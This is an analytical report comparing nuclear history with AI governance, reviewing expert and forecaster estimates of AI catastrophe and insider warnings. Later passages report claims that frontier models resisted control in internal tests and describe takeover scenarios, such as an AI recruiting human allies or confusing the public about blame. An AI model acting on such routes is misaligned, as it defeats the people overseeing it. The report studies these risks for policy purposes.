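The discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction much more plausible, but in January 1939 nobody had yet measured whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain one. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject anyway. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field, disagreed. Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction that might never happen and Szilard by assuming it would and taking precautions. In March, Szilard and his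 fellow physicist Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed not to publish.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree to keep its results secret. It published in March and again in April, and the second article reported a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* reported on the possibility of large fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day. Voluntary secrecy had lasted about three months, and it failed because a single group could end it by publishing.

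Szilard had more success with later results. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite badly and relied instead on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could sabotage. In 1940 he also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper describing how to make what we now call plutonium. It is hard to say how much either success mattered. Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. German scientists had understood the use of plutonium by July 1940 without Turner's help.

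Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now proposes a halt to superintelligence. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that she wanted to check whether he really had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, a story that would suit people who warn about AI. In Hatz's summary of her findings, Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, though he probably helped to bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could do.

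### How much uranium a bomb would need

By the end of 1939 physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but most doubted that anyone could build a practical bomb. Their doubt was about the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. If the critical mass was many tonnes, no aircraft could carry the bomb.

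In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in Britain, calculated the critical radius for a sphere of nearly pure uranium-235. They had no measurement of how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so they assumed a value, which meant a neutron would travel 2.6 cm on average before hitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A metal sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about 1 kg for a bomb.

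The calculation was very sensitive to the assumed likelihood of fission. If fission were half as likely, neutrons would travel twice as far, the radius would double and the mass would rise eightfold. Frisch and Peierls wrote that the critical size was the only uncertainty, that they were "fairly confident" of it, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the point. Their estimate was tens of times too low, though *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, a later physics paper, calls the analysis "fundamentally sound".

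*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) also credits the two men with foreseeing aspects of the Cold War. They had argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten to use a similar one.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 recommended strict secrecy and an immediate start on production. To find out whether Germany was working on a bomb, it suggested watching the uranium mines under German control and any German purchases of uranium abroad. The idea of detecting a weapons programme through its raw material therefore dates from the first practical bomb design.

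The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to check the idea. Its members began, according to the MAUD Committee's *MAUD report*, with "more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 they had concluded that a bomb would work. Their estimate of the uranium needed was much closer to what the United States eventually used:

| Date | Source | Amount of uranium |
|---|---|---|
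| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris | 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a neutron reflector |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg critical mass, about 1 kg for a bomb |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | about 11 kg for a bomb |
| August 1945 | The Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg, enriched to 80% |

The Hiroshima bomb would have worked with less uranium, since its designers used more than twice the critical mass. The committee's cost estimate was less accurate. It put the cost of a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Governments therefore committed themselves based on estimates, some of them badly wrong, that were right about the main question of whether a bomb was feasible.

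Good evidence was not enough by itself to make the United States act. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. According to the US Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, then asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to study critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results. In November 1941 the committee reported to the National Academy of Sciences that fission explosives might come to dominate military action within a few years. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in its first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three.

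### Control of uranium before the first test

The United States and Britain also set out to gain control of the world's uranium, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore. A Soviet spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported the effort in February 1945, five months before the first nuclear test. When the Soviet Union, then an ally, asked for a kilogram of purified uranium, American officials sent uranium they had deliberately left impure.

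Uranium was harder for the Soviet Union to get than information. Soviet spies collected an estimated 10,000 pages on the bomb. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow in September 1941, around the time American scientists learned of its results. But the Soviet programme was short of ore. Igor Kurchatov, who led it, said that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

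The monopoly could not last, since low-grade ore is common. Bush and his colleague James Conant said so in September 1944, and warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its low-grade ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about a year after the date Bush and Conant had feared.

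### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the laboratory that designed the bomb, took the question to Compton.

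The reaction could spread only if fusing nuclei added energy to the hot air faster than fast-moving electrons radiated it away. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski and others later did a more detailed calculation. Where they lacked data they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The group nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

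Compton is often said to have set a limit on the acceptable risk. This claim comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so a three-in-a-million chance meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

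People cite three in a million as a precedent for AI, but there are good reasons to doubt the story, and probably nobody applied that limit. The figure appears in Buck's paraphrase, at least fourteen years after the event. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities because it was impossible. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. These compared energy gains with losses, so they would not have produced odds of this kind. Horgan's summary of Buck's article also gives a different number, one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" is better attested, but it contains no number.

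After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. By March 1946 he was more confident. Bethe (1946) wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". They heated the surrounding air to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the elements in air take millions of years to burn. He still thought it essential to repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb. Such an analysis resembles the safety case a nuclear operator must now make before starting a reactor.

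Ord is less reassured, because the calculation could have been wrong. If there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and a mistake would have left a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition, that possibility alone would have put the risk at one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Physicists from the same laboratory did make a serious mistake in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would stay inert, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord also objects that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review of a question that concerned everyone on Earth.

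The objection applies more strongly to Bethe's first calculation than to his later argument. A threefold error would not have closed the gap he described in 1946, and he could check his argument against the stars instead of relying on the physicists' equations alone. Ord's complaint about the procedure still stands, because a few scientists who wanted the bomb to work decided in secret that it could not destroy the world.

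### Hiroshima and the Atomic Energy Act

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 70,000 people immediately and about 140,000 within five months. Conventional bombing had already killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one day that March, but people were shocked that one aircraft with one bomb could now kill on that scale. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the attempts at nuclear control between 1944 and 1951, reports that many expected the next major war to wipe out cities and kill millions.

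Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year, and President Truman signed it in August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country. Trading in uranium ore required a licence, and the commission could extend its controls to new materials after a formal finding. The Act also kept weapons information secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

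Few people in Washington disputed that the state should control nuclear technology. The fight was over whether the military or civilians should be in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely made the government's wartime monopoly permanent, so Hiroshima only partly explains the law. The government already owned the plants, and no private nuclear industry existed to object. A similar law for AI would mostly cover things that private companies already own.

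### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Scientists had proposed international control before the bombing. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. Churchill refused. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that Bohr only believed he had, and that his appeal mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. According to Physics Today, Szilard also asked for international control of all atomic materials before the first test, without success.

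Four months after Hiroshima, international control was official American policy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to give him leverage over the Soviet Union but changed his mind when it did not. In January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer led its technical advisers.

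The advisers thought inspection would not be enough. If countries ran their own enrichment plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to catch every diversion of material to weapons. The advisers therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous activities, which had military applications, and safe ones. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on the dangerous activities, owning all the mines and refineries and producing all the fissile material. Countries could do the safe work, such as running power stations, under licence and inspection.

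This arrangement would have made cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have had to judge what a national enrichment plant was for, because no country would have been allowed to have one. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed and each seized what was on its territory.

The division between safe and dangerous work rested partly on a mistake. The advisers thought the authority could "denature" fissile material, altering it so that it could still fuel a power station but could not explode. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. If governments had adopted the plan, they would have discovered that some of the work on the safe list was dangerous. A similar division for AI would need a reliable way to tell dangerous training runs from harmless ones.

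### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed it. His version would return mining and refining to private industry. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

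Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

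The order of the steps was a basic problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. It would have to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Starting with American disarmament would have put the risk on the United States instead.

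Inspection created a second difficulty. Inspections thorough enough to assure the United States that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have revealed where Soviet factories and defences were. Stalin's government regarded such access as a threat to its survival. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for many years.

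*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, attributes the plan's failure to governments' unwillingness to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would have been best for humanity. That was part of the reason, but this explanation makes both governments sound more short-sighted than they were. Each had reason to fear that it would be worse off if it cooperated and the other cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough.

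### From monopoly to the treaty of 1968

The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. By 1959 the American and Soviet arsenals held more than 10,000 warheads, including hydrogen bombs. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Governments created the IAEA in 1957 with far weaker powers than the Atomic Development Authority would have had. The IAEA could inspect civilian plants but did not own them.

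The 1968 treaty followed this spread and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), cited in Hatz's review, compare the treaty with the Baruch Plan. They argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, because both then gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. The Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, whereas the 1968 treaty preserved the advantage of both superpowers.

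This history does not fit Afina and Lewis's account of a known and quantifiable existential risk. When governments founded the treaty in 1968, they knew that a nuclear war could destroy their cities, but not whether it would end civilisation. Many people feared that it would, but scientists did not publish the first calculations of nuclear winter until the early 1980s.

### Does strict control need a disaster first?

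Calculations and laboratory measurements led the United States and Britain to control nuclear materials before anyone had exploded a bomb. On that evidence, they made much of the relevant physics secret, bought up most of the best uranium ore and misled an ally about the uranium they sent it.

But those controls restricted other countries and helped the governments that imposed them win a race. The same calculations justified both secrecy and building the bomb as fast as possible. An American rule that denies advanced chips to a rival is similar, and history suggests that a government may adopt such a rule before a disaster occurs. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also stop the leading countries from developing the technology themselves. Bohr tried unsuccessfully to get something closer to that in 1944.

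The claim has more support for agreements of this second kind. International control moved from private memoranda to official policy within months of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis made radical proposals acceptable, and they warn that governments may have to decide about AI before it causes such visible harm. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so calculations alone would probably not have brought agreement either.

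The failure is also a reason not to rely on a disaster to bring governments together. Hiroshima left no doubt about what the bomb could do, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could tell from it whether the other would cheat. The two governments reached agreement 23 years later, when their interests had changed, and no other city had been destroyed in the meantime. Better evidence of danger from AI could likewise leave the United States and China unable to trust each other's promises.

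This evidence all comes from one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution against drawing lessons from its outcome alone, since a single large shock might have changed it. The bombing of Hiroshima also coincided with the end of a world war and of wartime secrecy. Before August 1945, the public could not demand international control because it did not know about the bomb. Bohr's proposal might have failed because there had been no disaster or because there had been no public debate, and it is impossible to tell which from this case. People are already debating AI openly, which they could not do with the bomb before Hiroshima.

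Ord calls the wartime race "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers in the war looked into building a bomb and their programmes went differently. Comparing them helps to show what a country needed to succeed. The comparison is much weaker evidence about what would persuade a country to hold back, because none of the five governments tried to negotiate a halt during the war.

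## Expert surveys and forecasts that compare AI with nuclear war

Controls on AI inputs make sense only if an AI catastrophe is likely enough to matter. There are no past cases from which to estimate that chance, so researchers have asked people who might know. In the most useful studies, the same respondents estimate the risks of both AI and nuclear war. Some people give high numbers for every danger and others give low ones, and comparing two answers from the same people partly corrects for this.

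### Surveys of AI researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots. They made up about 5% of all such researchers. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could still have agreed that it was "plausible". But some respondents found the phrase "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement. The result shows that many specialists took the idea seriously before ChatGPT existed, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

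AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked for numbers instead. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of the question, each of which went to a different random group:

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
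|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median is twice as high, probably because the mention of control made respondents think of a particular scenario. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which is at the upper end of these medians. The means are higher still because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

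Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. AI Impacts asked about many other topics, so its sample is probably far less skewed, but nobody knows how the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

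Expert estimates can also be biased in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Some AI researchers may give low estimates because they have never encountered the main argument for existential risk, though those who know it may have sought it out because they were already worried.

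### AI and nuclear war in the same tournament

The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects.

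Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody could wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the AI figures from Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute:

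| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe suggests that, roughly, they expected 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, against 2% of nuclear ones. Whether AI is "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" therefore depends on whether danger means mass death or extinction.

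The expert column is less useful for comparing the two risks because different people forecast each one. About 30 AI experts forecast the AI outcomes and 13 nuclear experts forecast the nuclear ones. Each group gave higher figures for its own subject than the superforecasters did, which may be because experts know more about the subject or because people tend to study what they fear.

Neither definition covers a world in which AI systems permanently take control and most people survive. The tournament would not have counted this outcome as a catastrophe, even though it would be existential. Its figures therefore leave out part of the risk that most concerns supporters of strict controls.

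In their written arguments, sceptical participants said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and that it would need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of it.

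Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides' views changed little after four months of discussion, even though the organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

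Recruitment may explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

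The same comments describe a separate survey of the public, in which the median chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to the format, because they were more used to probabilities or already had firm views. That is reasonable, but the tournament did not test it, and even a much smaller effect could change the estimates severalfold.

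The two groups disagreed less about funding priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that did not yet spend anything on these risks. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger can therefore still want more work on AI risk, because governments have neglected it.

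### How the forecasts have held up

The tournament's participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of them underestimated the AI progress that followed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

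The evidence that the experts were also right about the risk is weak. The institute checked 38 questions on several subjects and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. People who did well on these questions did not lean toward any particular view about long-run risk.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Doubts about the pace of AI therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low figures, but the two groups' estimates still differed widely under the same assumption.

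The institute now runs a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament, under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

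| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk from all causes | about 30% | 67% |

The typical expert thinks that if AI progresses rapidly, it is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined. The panel did not give a separate figure for nuclear war, and some members found it hard to imagine any future catastrophe that did not involve AI. A nuclear war that began with an AI error might count as either an AI catastrophe or a non-AI one.

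Much therefore depends on which scenario is closer to the truth. According to AIgazine, the panel's experts had earlier given AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. This is strong evidence of rapid progress at mental tasks, though the rapid scenario also includes physical work. However, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some forecasts for 2025 had been too high.

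MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much more alarming figures from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years on current trends. But the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large, which few people would compare with nuclear war.

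The experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. According to the University of Queensland (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT said people would treat risks at that level as "intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison supports licensing more directly than it supports denying chips to whole countries.

### Warnings from inside the companies

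People who work at AI companies can use models that the public cannot, so they know things these forecasters did not. In November 2026, Mills reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

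Neither company denied this in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another researcher, whom Fortune (2026) names as Marks, said that the more senior employees were more concerned.

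The most precise warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

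A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This is compatible with his estimate of even odds over three years. A constant risk would have to be about 21% a year to reach even odds, but he expects much of the danger to come later in the period. The superforecasters of 2022 gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030, but they were forecasting mass death rather than loss of control, which Christiano thinks would probably kill many people.

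Sceptics suspect that such warnings serve the companies, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that, within two weeks, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models and filed to go public.

This objection is stronger against official statements than against most of the individual ones. An employee who holds shares stands to lose money if governments restrict AI, and Coxon gave up his job. Christiano, who said he was speaking as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. That would hold back the company whose parent foundation he helps to oversee. Coxon also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.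 If so, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe.

A more serious problem is that these people's views are not independent evidence. Researchers who already feared AI had a reason to join the companies' safety teams, and colleagues influence one another. Mills's sources are anonymous and not a random sample, so "many employees" could mean a large majority or a vocal minority.

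They are well placed to say whether the newest models obey their instructions, but they have no special insight into whether governments and armies could stop a system that escaped. A probability of takeover depends on both. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano argues that such a system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI or a government was to blame. This is a reasonable account of the politics, but it does not rest on inside information.

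### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI takeover. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. For an AI takeover, there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating a probability. Forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving precise figures hides how little evidence supports them.

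They add that a good record on ordinary questions reveals little about a forecaster's skill with rare disasters. Under the usual scoring rule, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%:

penalty for the rare disaster = (0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

penalty for saying 60% when the true chance is 50% = (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01

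The first forecast is a hundred times too high, but its scoring penalty is only a hundredth of the penalty for a modest error about an even bet. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of every rare disaster, or underestimate them all, and still be a superforecaster.

Long-range forecasts of world politics can have some value. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) examined predictions up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. However, the specialists' advantage disappeared in a hypothetical scenario where a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. One rare event can change the conclusion about who forecasts well, and an AI takeover would be such an event.

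Supporters of AI controls can reply that estimates of nuclear risk have the same faults. Forecasters in the tournament disagreed about how often nuclear catastrophes had happened. Most said never, because the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold of 10% of humanity, while others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon. One team wrote that this choice alone could change the forecast tenfold or more.

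Some forecasters used the "rule of three", under which we can be about 95% confident that something that has not happened in *n* years has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3/77, or about 3.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95%, so the historical record is compatible with almost any forecast for the century. The likely death toll is also uncertain.

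Nuclear specialists also disagree with superforecasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was about 5% among experts and about 1% among superforecasters.

The reply is partly right, because if unreliable probabilities ruled out action, governments would have to give up much of their nuclear policy too. But governments adopted nuclear safeguards without relying on estimates of the odds of war, because they knew what a bomb could do and which materials it needed. The AI figures also deserve less trust than the nuclear ones. Nuclear forecasters have to guess whether leaders will use weapons that already exist, while AI forecasters have to guess whether AI will become capable of a takeover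 as well as whether it will try.

A government that ignores these figures and leaves advanced AI uncontrolled is still assuming that the probability is low. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a population of 8 billion, which would justify a great deal of spending if the number were reliable. If it is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is about 300,000 lives, which is still well worth preventing but would not justify the same sacrifices.

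Governments can allow for this by asking how much a policy depends on the exact figure. A rule that sellers must report who buys advanced chips could be worth having whether the superforecasters' estimate or the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right. Halting AI progress worldwide for decades would require giving up far more, so its supporters need a good reason to believe the higher figures, and opinion surveys cannot provide one.

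## Controlled tests of dangerous abilities

Experiments can measure what AI does, which surveys of people's beliefs about it cannot. Testers give a model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and count how often it succeeds. To test whether AI would help people do harm, they measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than with other resources. This requires a comparison group that works without AI.

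### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In early 2025 AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. A high score shows that a model can give good advice, but not that a beginner could follow it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether novices could use such advice, at least at a computer. They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four sets where Zhang could compare them. The models often scored higher alone than with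 a novice using them, so the novices were getting less help than the models could give.

Laboratory work also takes practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran what it calls the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless research virus as the stand-in.

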